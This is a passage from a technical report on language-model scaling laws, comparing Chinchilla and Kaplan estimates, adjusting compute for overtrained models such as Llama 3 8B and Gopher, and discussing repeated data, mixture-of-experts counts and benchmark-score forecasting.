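The original gap was 0.23. In this experiment, leaving out the embeddings is enough to produce all of it, and poor tuning of the learning rate would produce about 40 per cent. The schedule that Hoffmann and colleagues blamed has a small effect in the opposite direction. The shifts add up to more than the gap and were measured on models far smaller than any a developer would use, so they indicate only roughly how much each cause contributed.

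Porian and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' study in larger experiments and found three causes of its disagreement with Hoffmann and colleagues. According to Pearce and Song's summary, the most important was the compute missing from the count. Much of it belongs to the output layer, which turns the network's final result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The second was warmup, the opening phase of training in which the learning rate rises to its full value. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup length for every model, which was too long for the small ones and made them look less efficient than they were. The third was incomplete tuning of the optimiser's settings. Both teams thus identify the counting as the main cause, and both explanations are consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent.

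The same choices affect the relation between compute and loss. Kaplan and colleagues' curve for the total loss has an exponent of 0.057. With the corrected Chinchilla coefficients, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178, or by 34 per cent for every tenfold increase in compute. Pearce and Song fitted a curve without a floor to simulated small models and got an exponent of 0.066 to 0.069, close to Kaplan and colleagues' figure. A curve without a floor can therefore fit small models well but predict the loss of large ones incorrectly.

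### How far a miscount can move the result

Hoffmann and colleagues' parameter counts are also open to question. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues recalculated the counts for 50 models from their published widths and depths. None matched the count that had been listed. The recalculated counts were lower by 7 per cent on average and by up to 15 per cent. When Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the loss formula with these counts, the optimum stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

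They then distorted the model sizes to see what it would take to change the result. Multiplying every size by the same number changes A but barely affects α, so the optimal ratio moves up or down but remains constant across budgets.

Adding or subtracting a fixed number of parameters distorts the fit more, because it changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. The smallest model has only 42 million parameters. Subtracting 40 million from every model lowers α to 0.20, and adding 40 million raises it to 0.48. With β near 0.37, the parameter exponent is about 0.65 after the subtraction and 0.43 after the addition. Leaving out the embeddings is roughly a subtraction of this kind, and it also raises the exponent.

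Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla result. Their tests show that bookkeeping errors of a plausible size would not overturn it. But every test refits the same set of runs, so they cannot show whether training on different text or with a different recipe would also give a ratio of 20.

### Bias in isoFLOP curves

A team that uses isoFLOP curves must choose which model sizes to train before it knows where the optimum is. Czech and colleagues simulated the effect of guessing wrong. If the tested sizes are off-centre by the same factor at every budget, the estimated optimum is also off by a constant factor, but the estimated exponent is still correct. If the tested sizes move further from the optimum as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong as well.

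Czech and colleagues checked by eye for these problems in the curves published by Hoffmann and colleagues and those published for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek LLM, an early model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. At some budgets, most of the models lie on one side of the curve's lowest point, and the imbalance appears to change from budget to budget. They do not claim to have measured the error in all three studies.

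For Llama 3, they recovered the individual points from Meta's figure and fitted parabolas that reproduced Meta's published exponent for tokens, 0.537. They then fitted the full loss formula to the same points. At 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the compute of the largest Llama 3 model, the parabolas gave an optimal token count about 60 per cent higher than the formula did. At a fixed budget, more tokens means fewer parameters by the same factor, so the two estimates of optimal tokens per parameter differ by a factor of about 2.6. Meta's model has 405 billion parameters and, by the 6ND rule, about 39 tokens per parameter. If the parabolas put the optimum near that ratio, the loss formula puts it near 15.

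Even so, training at the parabolas' optimum would have wasted only 6.5 per cent of the compute, or about $1.4 million, because the loss changes little near its minimum. When Czech and colleagues removed badly placed points and dropped budgets where the curve hardly bent, the two methods nearly agreed. They measured the error against the loss formula, so their estimate of its size assumes the formula is correct.

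### Runs at a single ratio

Fitting the whole formula avoids the parabola, but it needs runs at a wide range of tokens-to-parameters ratios. Many developers now train every model in a series at 20 tokens per parameter and fit a scaling law to the results. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that it is hardly possible to separate the effects of model size and data using such runs.

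A simple case shows why. Suppose that α and β are both 1/3 and that every run has 27 tokens per parameter. The cube root of 27 is 3, so the size and data terms add up to

(A + B/3) / N^(1/3).

We can estimate the sum A + B/3 from the runs, but not A and B separately. If the sum is 600, all three rows of this table fit every run equally well. When both exponents are 1/3, the optimal ratio is (B/A)³.

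| A | B | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 600 | 3.4 |
| 300 | 900 | 27 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 216 |

In practice α and β differ slightly, so a fit can in principle separate the two terms, but a little noise in the losses is enough to hide the difference. Kricheli and colleagues calculate that, for the published Chinchilla exponents, the confidence interval for A would be about 10,000 times as wide as the interval for the sum.

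Hoffmann and colleagues' study does not have this problem, because their runs cover ratios from 0.04 to 341. Kricheli and colleagues checked 24 published designs against a threshold for adequate coverage, and 11 passed, including Hoffmann and colleagues' design. Most of the 13 failures were mild. They leave the split between size and data weakly determined but do not make the fit useless.

The team also trained two sets of models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One set used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined ten model sizes with 12 amounts of text, giving a much wider range of ratios. The wider set led to better predictions for new models in 97 per cent of 1,500 comparisons. On Wikipedia text, the narrow set implied that the best model size grows with compute as C^0.36, and the wide set implied C^0.68. Neither figure is a credible estimate for large models,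 particularly as the fit to the wide set put the loss floor at zero, but the difference shows how much the choice of runs can affect the result.

It is less clear that wider coverage helps at larger scale. Kricheli and colleagues drew subsets from ten public collections of training runs, and the subsets with wider coverage gave the better prediction only about half the time. Few of the narrow subsets contained only runs at a single ratio, the case where their mathematical argument is strongest.

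### Similar exponents, different ratios

The optimal ratio is harder to determine than the exponents because it depends strongly on A and B. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that α and β are both 1/3 in all current language models and that only the coefficients vary with the data and the design.

Their argument for the data exponent concerns softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. When one token is much more likely than the others, softmax responds very unevenly to changes in the scores. In their analysis, this slows learning so that the extra loss falls only as the inverse cube root of training time. For model size, they argue that the extra loss has two parts, one inversely proportional to the network's width and the other to its depth. Doubling both width and depth therefore halves this loss. It also multiplies the number of parameters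 by eight, because that number grows with the width squared times the depth, so the exponent is again 1/3.

Liu and Gore tested this on Hoffmann and colleagues' recovered runs and on Farseer, a family of models trained by another team. They grouped the runs by compute, found the best model size in each group, and got N ∝ C^0.51 for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and C^0.52 for Farseer. These values are good evidence that model size and data should grow at nearly equal rates, since the method allows the best size to grow at any rate. The evidence that the exponents are exactly 1/3 is weaker, because fitting them freely to Farseer gives 0.30 for size and 0.35 for data, and because Liu and Gore had excluded the runs with the highest losses as undertrained.

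Liu and Gore's estimates of the optimal ratio are much less stable. When they described Hoffmann and colleagues' models by parameter count alone, the fitted coefficients gave about 24 tokens per parameter. When they entered width and depth separately, the same runs gave 36. B/A differs by only 15 per cent between the two fits, but the optimal ratio depends on its cube and so differs by about 50 per cent. The estimate is 21 for Farseer and 60, with an uncertainty of 38, for Pythia, another family of public models. Liu and Gore suggest that Pythia's high figure may partly result from its training recipe, which used a large, constant batch size (the amount of text a model processes between updates).

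The optimal ratio also depends on the training text. Besiroglu and colleagues report that the DeepSeek LLM team compared datasets and found that the optimal number of tokens per parameter was lower for higher-quality data. This fits the formula. If better text lowers B by 10 per cent and both exponents are 1/3, the optimal ratio falls by 27 per cent. The DeepSeek team also found that cleaner data led to a higher parameter exponent, and Pearce and Song note that the team offered this as a partial explanation for Kaplan and colleagues' result.

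Outside text-only models, the optimal model size and amount of training data can grow at clearly different rates as compute increases. Czech and colleagues cite a model of mixed audio and text, for which β is 1.6 times α, and a model of several media at once, for which β is 1.9 times α. The optimal model size would then grow as about C^0.61 in the first case and C^0.66 in the second.

### Exponents, ratio and predicted loss

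The next table lists the estimates for text. The first two rows give ratios for Gopher's compute budget, and the last two give ratios for the compute budget of the largest Llama 3 model.

| Runs and method | Exponent for parameters | Optimal tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla runs, loss formula, without the five outliers | 0.51 | 18 |
| Chinchilla runs, loss formula, with the outliers | 0.57 | 6 |
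| Chinchilla runs, loss exponents fixed at 1/3 | 0.51 (from grouped runs) | 24 or 36 |
| Farseer runs, loss exponents fixed at 1/3 | 0.52 (from grouped runs) | 21 |
| Llama 3 runs, parabolas | 0.46 | about 39 |
| Llama 3 runs, loss formula | not reported | about 15 |

The near-equal exponents are the best-established part of the Chinchilla result. Different teams have found them using different text and methods, and the one large study that disagreed had a flaw that explains its answer. The estimates still vary enough to matter over long extrapolations. If compute grows a hundredfold, the optimal ratio rises by 45 per cent with an exponent of 0.46 but falls by almost half with an exponent of 0.57.

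Twenty training tokens per parameter is a reasonable central estimate for ordinary text, but the true optimum for a given model could easily be two or three times higher or lower. A developer who uses 20 wastes little compute as a result of this uncertainty, but it is harder to tell how far an individual model is from its optimum.

The fits are least reliable at predicting the loss itself. The table below shows the losses predicted by three fits to largely the same runs. Czech and colleagues did the refit of 217 runs.

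| Parameters | Training tokens | Original fit | Corrected fit | Refit of 217 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.531 | 2.530 | 2.525 |
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.967 | 2.000 | 2.031 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.921 | 1.974 | 2.023 |
| 10 billion | 10 trillion | 1.940 | 2.014 | 2.078 |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.795 | 1.878 | 1.948 |

The fits agree closely at 1 billion parameters, where there were many runs. At Chinchilla's size, their predicted losses differ by about 0.05 from one fit to the next. By the original formula, reaching a loss 0.05 higher than Chinchilla's would take about a quarter of Chinchilla's compute. The gaps are wider for a small model trained on a very large amount of text and for a model with about 14 times Chinchilla's parameters and training tokens.

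The fits also give different estimates of how much the better split should have helped Chinchilla. The original formula predicts a loss 2.4 per cent lower than Gopher's, the corrected one 1.3 per cent, and the refit of 217 runs only 0.4 per cent. The two lower estimates strengthen the suspicion that Chinchilla's other changes contributed a good deal to its actual improvement.

The formula itself may be part of the problem, because it assumes that model size and data affect the loss independently. *Skaling* (2026) tests it on the Farseer runs and finds that its error when extrapolating far outside the fitted range is about three times its error within the range. Fitting the formula to only an L-shaped selection of the runs makes the extrapolation error four times as large as fitting it to all of them. An alternative formula that lets size and data interact reduces the extrapolation error by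 84 per cent when both formulas are fitted to the L-shaped selection, but by only 6 per cent when they are fitted to all the runs.

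## Adjusting for models trained off the optimal ratio

To compare the methods behind two models, an analyst needs to know how much compute each would have needed with the best split between model size and training data. Few recent models have that split. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter, which is over 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. Gopher was well below the ratio, with about 1 token per parameter. The loss formula can correct for deviations in either direction, but the size of the correction depends heavily on which published coefficients analysts use.

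### Why developers overtrain

The Chinchilla split gives the lowest loss for a given training budget and ignores what it costs to run the finished model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* adds that cost. Running a model takes about 2 operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes, compared with 6 per token in training. Suppose a developer wants to reach a certain loss and expects the model to handle D_inf tokens over its lifetime. The developer should then choose, among all the combinations of N and D that reach that loss, the one that minimises

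6 × N × D + 2 × N × D_inf.

The compute needed to run a model grows with the model's size but not with the amount of text it was trained on. The more use a developer expects, the more total compute they can save by training a smaller model on more text.

A 7-billion-parameter model can match the loss of a Chinchilla-style model with 13 billion parameters if it is trained on more data. If the model will process 2 trillion tokens at inference, the smaller one needs about 0.7 × 10²² FLOP more for training but 2.4 × 10²² less for inference, which reduces total compute by 1.7 × 10²² FLOP, or 17 per cent. These figures use the original Chinchilla coefficients. With the corrected coefficients, the net saving is slightly larger, at about 2.0 × 10²² FLOP. When the number of inference tokens is small compared with the training data, the Chinchilla split between parameters and training tokens is close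 to optimal.

The case for a small model is often stronger when measured in money than in FLOP. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* assumes that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed in training but only 1 per cent when generating text. For a model of 70-billion-parameter quality that handles 2 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla split uses 1.3 per cent more FLOP than the most compute-efficient choice but costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one. Small models also respond faster and fit on machines with less memory.

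Meta has trained each generation of its small models on more tokens per parameter. LLaMA 7B was trained on 1 trillion tokens (143 per parameter), Llama 2 7B on 2 trillion (286 per parameter), and Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion (1,875 per parameter).

### The compute-optimal equivalent

The compute-optimal equivalent of a model is the smallest training compute that would reach the same loss. To find it from a fitted loss formula:

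1. Put the model's N and D into the formula and add up the size term A/N^α and the data term B/D^β. The sum is the reducible loss.
2. Divide that sum as the optimal split would. At the optimum, α times the size term equals β times the data term, so the size term is a share β/(α + β) of the sum and the data term is the rest.
3. Work backwards from each term to the parameters and tokens that produce it: N_eq = (A/size term)^(1/α) and D_eq = (B/data term)^(1/β).
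4. The equivalent is 6 × N_eq × D_eq. Divide the model's actual compute by it to get the adjustment factor.

For Gopher, the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues give a size term of 0.050 and a data term of 0.132, for a reducible loss of 0.182. An optimal model with that loss would have terms of 0.094 and 0.089. Those correspond to 47 billion parameters and 0.89 trillion tokens, which take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Gopher took 5.0 × 10²³ by the 6ND rule, so its adjustment factor is 2.0. (The count has to follow the same rule on both sides. With Hoffmann and colleagues' higher figure for Gopher's compute, the factor would come out at 2.3.)

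Llama 3 8B has the opposite imbalance. Its size term is 0.173 and its data term is only 0.032, for a total of 0.205. The equivalent model has 34 billion parameters and takes 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train on 0.64 trillion tokens. Training Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so its factor is 5.5.

The next table repeats the calculation for other models and with the original coefficients, both unrounded and as published. The papers do not report any of these factors, which were calculated for this report from the papers' coefficients.

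| Model | Tokens per parameter | Factor, corrected fit | Factor, original unrounded | Factor, original as published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 39 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA 7B | 143 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 286 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,875 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

Two fits to largely the same training runs give estimates for Llama 3 8B that differ almost threefold. Rounding explains a little of the difference (2.5 against 2.0), and the search that stopped too early explains the rest. The fits differ most in how much a small model gains from training on a lot of text. Going from 1 trillion to 15 trillion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.053 with the corrected coefficients and by 0.095 with the published ones.

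Llama 3 8B's factor of 5.5 means that about four-fifths of its training compute was beyond what the equivalent 34-billion-parameter model needed, but Meta can recover this through savings at inference. The extra training took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the smaller model saves about 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP on each token it handles. The savings match the extra training compute after about 11 trillion tokens, or three years at 10 billion tokens a day. With the original unrounded coefficients, the break-even point is 10 trillion tokens, so the fits agree much better on this than on the factor. Measured in chip time, break-even comes much earlier because models generate text so slowly.

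### Why the factors move in opposite directions

Changing from the corrected fit to the published one nearly doubles Gopher's factor and cuts Llama 3 8B's by almost two-thirds. A rewritten version of the loss formula makes the reason easy to see. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, express the loss in terms of compute C and tokens per parameter M. If α and β are equal, it becomes

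L(C, M) = E + (a × M^η + b × M^−η) × C^−η, with η = α/2.

The bracket depends only on the ratio, and the last factor only on the budget. A model's adjustment factor therefore depends only on how far its ratio is from the best one. If x is the model's tokens per parameter divided by the optimal number, the adjustment factor is

[(x^η + x^−η)/2]^(1/η).

If both exponents are 1/3, as Liu and Gore argue, η is 1/6. A model whose ratio is off by a factor of 2 in either direction then needs only 4 per cent more compute to reach the same loss. A model off by a factor of 10 needs 54 per cent more, and one off by a factor of 100 needs five times the compute.

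Gopher's ratio is below any plausible optimum, and Llama 3 8B's is far above. Assuming a higher optimum therefore puts Gopher further from it and Llama 3 8B closer to it, as this table shows for η = 1/6.

| Assumed optimal tokens per parameter | Gopher's factor | Llama 3 8B's factor |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.3 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

The original fit gives an optimum of 50 to 60 tokens per parameter at these budgets, or above 80 with the rounded coefficients. The corrected fit gives 19. Some published estimates are more than three times higher or lower than 20, so even with a careful calculation, Llama 3 8B's factor could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 10. The uncertainty is small for a model with 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, because the curve is flat near its minimum.

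### What happens without an adjustment

An overtrained recent model used more compute than its loss required. If an analyst takes that compute at face value, the model's methods look less efficient than they are. An undertrained early model also used more compute than it needed, which makes the old methods look worse and later progress look larger. The two errors pull in opposite directions:

unadjusted gain = adjusted gain × (early model's factor / recent model's factor).

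In the invented example of models A and B, the factors were 2 and 1.5, so a true gain of 3 appeared as 4.

For Gopher and Llama 3 8B, the corrected coefficients give a ratio of 2.0/5.5, or 0.36, so an unadjusted comparison would show only about a third of the improvement in methods between the two. The published coefficients give 3.9/2.0, so the same comparison would show twice the true improvement. The adjustment therefore raises the estimate under the corrected coefficients and lowers it under the published ones, and the two adjusted gains differ by a factor of more than 5. Because the models came out a little over two years apart, the yearly rates of improvement differ by a factor of about 2.

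That pair comes from opposite ends of the range. A dataset with many models would include some near the optimum, and the errors would partly average out. But if early models tend to be undertrained and late ones overtrained, the remaining errors would grow with release date and look like a trend in methods.

The corrected fit is more reliable, so ignoring the split more likely hides progress between these two models than exaggerates it.

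### Whether to adjust at all

One objection to this adjustment is that researchers can get better at choosing how to split compute between model size and training data, which is why Ho and colleagues count the Chinchilla split as algorithmic progress. Correcting for Gopher's inefficient split leaves one of the more important discoveries of the period out of the comparison.

The argument doesn't carry over to Llama 3 8B. Meta knew about the trade-off and overtrained the model to make it cheaper to run. A developer with the same knowledge who cared only about training compute could have reached the same loss with less of it, and an estimate of what current methods can do should account for that.

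Which models to adjust therefore depends on the purpose of the estimate. To isolate improvements in architecture, optimisation and data, an analyst should adjust both models. To find how much less compute a well-informed developer needs today than the best developers used in 2021, it makes sense to adjust only the recent model, so that the better split between parameters and data counts as progress. With the corrected coefficients, adjusting both models multiplies the unadjusted gain between Gopher and Llama 3 8B by 2.7, while adjusting only Llama 3 8B multiplies it by 5.5. An analyst who wants to know how much compute developers used for each model doesn't need to adjust either one.

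Nobody has trained the compute-optimal equivalent of Llama 3 8B, and the calculation assumes that coefficients fitted to DeepMind's 2022 models also describe how Meta's models would have behaved at a different size. If Meta's training text was better than DeepMind's, for instance, the optimal ratio would be lower and Llama 3 8B would be further from it. A scaling law fitted to the developer's own training runs would be preferable, but outsiders seldom have one.

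### Testing the formula on long training runs

By Kricheli and colleagues' count, most of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs had fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B has more than five times as many as the run with the highest ratio.

Gadre and colleagues tested whether loss stays predictable away from the optimal ratio. They trained 104 models with 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters on three collections of web text, at 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted the rewritten formula to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. They then used it to predict the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, or 640 per parameter. The prediction was within 0.7 per cent of the actual loss, although that run took 300 times the compute of the five small ones combined.

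By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the 0.7 per cent error in loss is about 4 per cent of that model's reducible loss, which corresponds to an error of 20 to 25 per cent in compute. That would still be a good result for an adjustment of this kind, and much better than the threefold disagreement over Llama 3 8B. But Gadre and colleagues fitted the formula's coefficients to their own runs, with one architecture and the same text for fitting and prediction, while an analyst comparing models from several developers has to borrow coefficients. When Gadre and colleagues trained models on C4's web pages and tested them on code, the predictions were often far off.

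Their results also support treating the optimum as a range. Models trained at 10, 40 and 80 tokens per parameter were roughly on the compute-optimal frontier, much like those at 20. With η = 1/6 and an optimum of 20, a model trained at a ratio of 80 needs about 17 per cent more compute to reach the same loss, but at equal compute its reducible loss is under 3 per cent higher. At a ratio of 5, the models fell off the trend and scaling became unreliable. This is a problem for the earliest models in the comparison, as Gopher and its contemporaries had ratios between 0.5 and 2.

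*Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* goes further into overtraining, with 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The smallest had up to 10,000 training tokens per parameter and the others at most 1,000. Some researchers had suspected that a small model eventually stops improving with more text. The loss kept falling in all of these experiments, with no sign of a plateau, so a factor for Llama 3 8B is at least meaningful.

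But the loss fell more slowly than the formula predicts. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* shows this by fitting the formula several times, first to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter and then to sets that include longer and longer runs. The fitted curve gets flatter each time. Applying the four steps above to the published coefficients gives these factors for Llama 3 8B.

| Runs used for the fit | Llama 3 8B's factor |
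|---|---|
| Up to 100 tokens per parameter | 1.3 |
| Up to 250 | 2.1 |
| Up to 500 | 4.2 |
| All runs, up to 10,000 | about 9 |

None of these is a good estimate for Llama 3 8B. The coefficients have only two decimal places, there were few runs, and no version of the fit matches the longest runs of the 150-million-parameter model. The fit to all the runs puts the best ratio at about 2 tokens per parameter for this loss, which is hard to reconcile with Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher. The trend in the table is more informative than any single row. A law fitted mostly at ordinary ratios overestimates the benefit of additional text, so it makes heavily overtrained models look closer to optimal than they are. If this also holds for DeepMind's runs, even 5.5 may be too low for Llama 3 8B.

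The same bias affects comparisons between generations of a model. Llama 3 8B is better than Llama 2 7B partly because it was trained on 7.5 times as much text, and partly because Meta improved the text and the design. An analyst who uses the Chinchilla formula to subtract the effect of the extra text will probably subtract too much and underestimate the effect of those improvements.

### Repeated text

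Developers who run short of text pass over the same data several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs, to find out how much a repeated token is worth. They replace D in the loss formula with an effective amount of data,

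D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

where U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repeats after the first pass. They estimate the constant R* at about 15. Four epochs then count as 3.7 passes over fresh text and sixteen epochs as 10.5. No number of repeats can be worth more than 16 fresh passes in total. Compute still depends on all the tokens processed, so an analyst should use D′ for the loss and the full D for the compute.

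The formula fits the observation that repeating the data a few times does almost no harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5 per cent higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. Muennighoff and colleagues apply a similar discount to parameters beyond the number that suits the unique text, and these extra parameters lose value faster than repeated tokens. With 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a model with 27 per cent fewer parameters than the Chinchilla rule recommends, trained for more epochs, reached a lower loss than the model of the recommended size.

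Later measurements are less favourable to repetition. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models of 23 million to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs. For each model size they also trained a series of models on fresh text only, so that they could read off how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A second epoch was worth 87 to 102 per cent of fresh text. After that the value fell faster than Muennighoff and colleagues' formula implies. Repeated tokens were worth on average half as much as fresh ones once the number of epochs reached about

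2.7 × (D/N)^0.24,

which is between 5 and 6 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 10 at 300. With R* at 15, the older formula puts this point at about 25 epochs whatever the ratio.

Chai and Xiong attribute part of the disagreement in this field to the form of such laws. If D′ can never be smaller than U, extra epochs can never make a model worse. In about a quarter of the repeated runs where they could check, the loss was higher than after a single pass. Muennighoff and colleagues had noticed the same weakness, since their formula greatly underestimates the loss of models trained for 44 epochs. Chai and Xiong get a much better fit by keeping the full D in the data term and adding a separate cost that depends on

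(number of epochs − 1) × N/U.

The penalty for repeating text grows with the number of repeats and shrinks as the unique text per parameter increases. Repetition therefore matters far more for large models trained on limited text than for small overtrained ones. If Llama 3 8B's 15 trillion training tokens had been four passes over 3.75 trillion unique tokens, its adjustment factor would rise only from 5.5 to 5.6 under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, because nearly all of its reducible loss comes from its size.

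A compute-optimal model with 1 trillion parameters, however, would need about nine passes over MassiveText. Under Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, these are worth 7.2 passes' worth of fresh data, and the adjustment factor is about 1.3 with the corrected Chinchilla coefficients. If repeats lose value as fast as Chai and Xiong found, the nine passes are worth fewer than five, and the factor is at least 1.9. Chai and Xiong's largest model in this experiment had less than a thousandth as many parameters, so the 1.9 figure is a long extrapolation.

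Even knowing the number of epochs isn't always enough to correct for repeated data, because the order of the repeats can also affect loss. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next gave a loss up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than spreading out the same number of repeats. Analysts who know only the total number of training tokens cannot correct for repetition at all.

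### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, many parts of the network exist in several versions, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The model therefore has two parameter counts, the total it stores and the active count that processes a given token. Training compute depends on the active count, so the usual rule becomes 6 × active parameters × D. It is much less clear which count belongs in the loss formula, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted theirs to dense models, where the two are the same.

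The choice can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Take an invented model with 1 trillion parameters in total, 50 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens. It uses 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With the corrected coefficients, the two counts give:

| Count used for the loss | Tokens per parameter | Compute-optimal equivalent | Adjustment factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active, 50 billion | 200 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.7 |
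| Total, 1 trillion | 10 | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.05 |

With the active parameter count, the model looks moderately overtrained. With the total count, it appears to match a dense model trained with 20 times its compute, but this assumes that a parameter in a rarely used expert is worth as much as one that processes every token. The two estimates of equivalent compute differ by a factor of more than 30.

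The real value of the extra parameters is somewhere in between, and probably changes with scale. Hoffmann and colleagues mention early models of this kind, such as the Switch transformer with 1.7 trillion parameters and GLaM with 1.2 trillion, which gained a large effective size for relatively little compute. They also cite Clark and colleagues (2022), who found that adding experts helps less as models grow. Clark and colleagues trained every model on the same number of tokens, which Hoffmann and colleagues think may have made the benefit look smaller than it is.

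For measuring progress in methods, the active parameter count is the safer choice in both places. Mixture-of-experts designs are an innovation, and with the active count, any advantage they have over a dense model with the same number of active parameters appears as a gain from better methods. With the total count, the adjustment would attribute much of that gain to size and data. The drawback of the active count is that the best number of tokens per active parameter may not be 20, so a factor such as 1.7 may partly result from applying a dense model's optimum to a different kind of network.

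## From training loss to benchmark scores

The adjustment for overtrained models starts from loss, but most comparisons have to start from benchmark scores, which Hoffmann and colleagues' formula does not predict. The split of compute between model size and training data that gives the lowest loss on a broad mixture of text may not be the best one for a particular test, and the same gain in score can correspond to a threefold or a thirtyfold difference in compute.

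### Losses from different developers

Suppose two models each give a 100-byte passage a probability of e⁻⁵⁰, but one model's tokenizer splits it into 25 tokens and the other's into 20. The first model's loss is 50/25 = 2.0 nats per token and the second's is 50/20 = 2.5, although they predict the passage equally well. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens gives both models the same loss, 0.5 nats or 0.72 bits per byte.

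The choice of test text has no such simple fix. A model trained on more code will usually have a lower loss on code and a higher one on encyclopaedia articles, so the ranking of two models can depend on the text. At a minimum, the analyst has to measure both models' loss on the same passages. This is often impossible with models available only through a company's servers, because the company may not reveal the probabilities needed to calculate the loss.

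### The S-shaped score curve

A model that guesses on a four-choice test scores 25 per cent. As training compute grows, the score stays near that floor for a while, then climbs, and finally flattens out as it approaches 100 per cent. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe this S-shape with a simple formula. They first rescale the accuracy Q so that guessing counts as zero:

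Q′ = (Q − chance)/(1 − chance)

They then fit

−ln Q′ = A/C^α,

where A and α differ from one benchmark to the next.

On a hypothetical four-choice benchmark with α = 1/3, moving from one score to another multiplies the required compute by the cube of the ratio between the two scores' values of −ln Q′.

| Gain in score | −ln Q′ before | −ln Q′ after | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 2.71 | 1.61 | 4.8 |
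| 50% to 60% | 1.10 | 0.76 | 3.0 |
| 70% to 80% | 0.51 | 0.31 | 4.5 |
| 80% to 90% | 0.31 | 0.14 | 10 |
| 85% to 95% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 34 |

Each row shows a ten-point increase in benchmark score. A new method that raises a model's score from 50 to 60 per cent at the same compute has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, while one that raises it from 85 to 95 per cent has a compute-equivalent gain of 34.

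The effect of measurement errors on the compute estimate grows in the same way. On this curve, overestimating a score of 60 per cent by one point raises the compute estimate by 12 per cent, while the same error at 95 per cent doubles it. On a 500-question test, chance variation alone gives a standard error of about one point at 95 per cent.

The true ceiling is also uncertain, because many benchmarks contain ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys. If the best possible score on the invented benchmark is 95 per cent, going from 80 to 90 per cent takes 34 times the compute instead of 10 times, while the factor for going from 50 to 60 per cent hardly changes (3.3 instead of 3.0). For this reason, Krajewski and colleagues offer a version of their formula with a lower ceiling.

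Real curves can be even flatter. *Trajectory Soup* (2026) fits average accuracy to the compute spent on mid-training, a stage that follows the main training run. With the standard recipe, the fitted score rises only from 66.52 to 66.92 per cent when the budget increases sixfold. The new recipe reaches 68.36 per cent at the smaller budget. If the standard recipe's curve levels off below that score, no amount of compute would let it match the new recipe, so the compute-equivalent gain has no finite value.

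### Predicting a score in two steps

Developers usually forecast a benchmark score by first predicting loss, then predicting the score from that loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta did this for Llama 3. The team first related training compute to the loss on the correct answers of ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of grade-school science questions. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from that loss to accuracy.

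Bhagia and colleagues extended the method to eight benchmarks and to overtrained models. They trained a "ladder" of 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Their two targets were a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens and a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 5 trillion. The ladder took less than 1 per cent of the compute of the two targets combined. The forecast works as follows:

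1. Measure each small model's task loss, which is its loss on the correct answers in bits per byte.
2. Fit the Chinchilla formula to these losses, with new coefficients for each benchmark, and use it to predict the target's task loss from its N and D.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve from task loss to accuracy, using about 1,400 saved stages of the small models' training.
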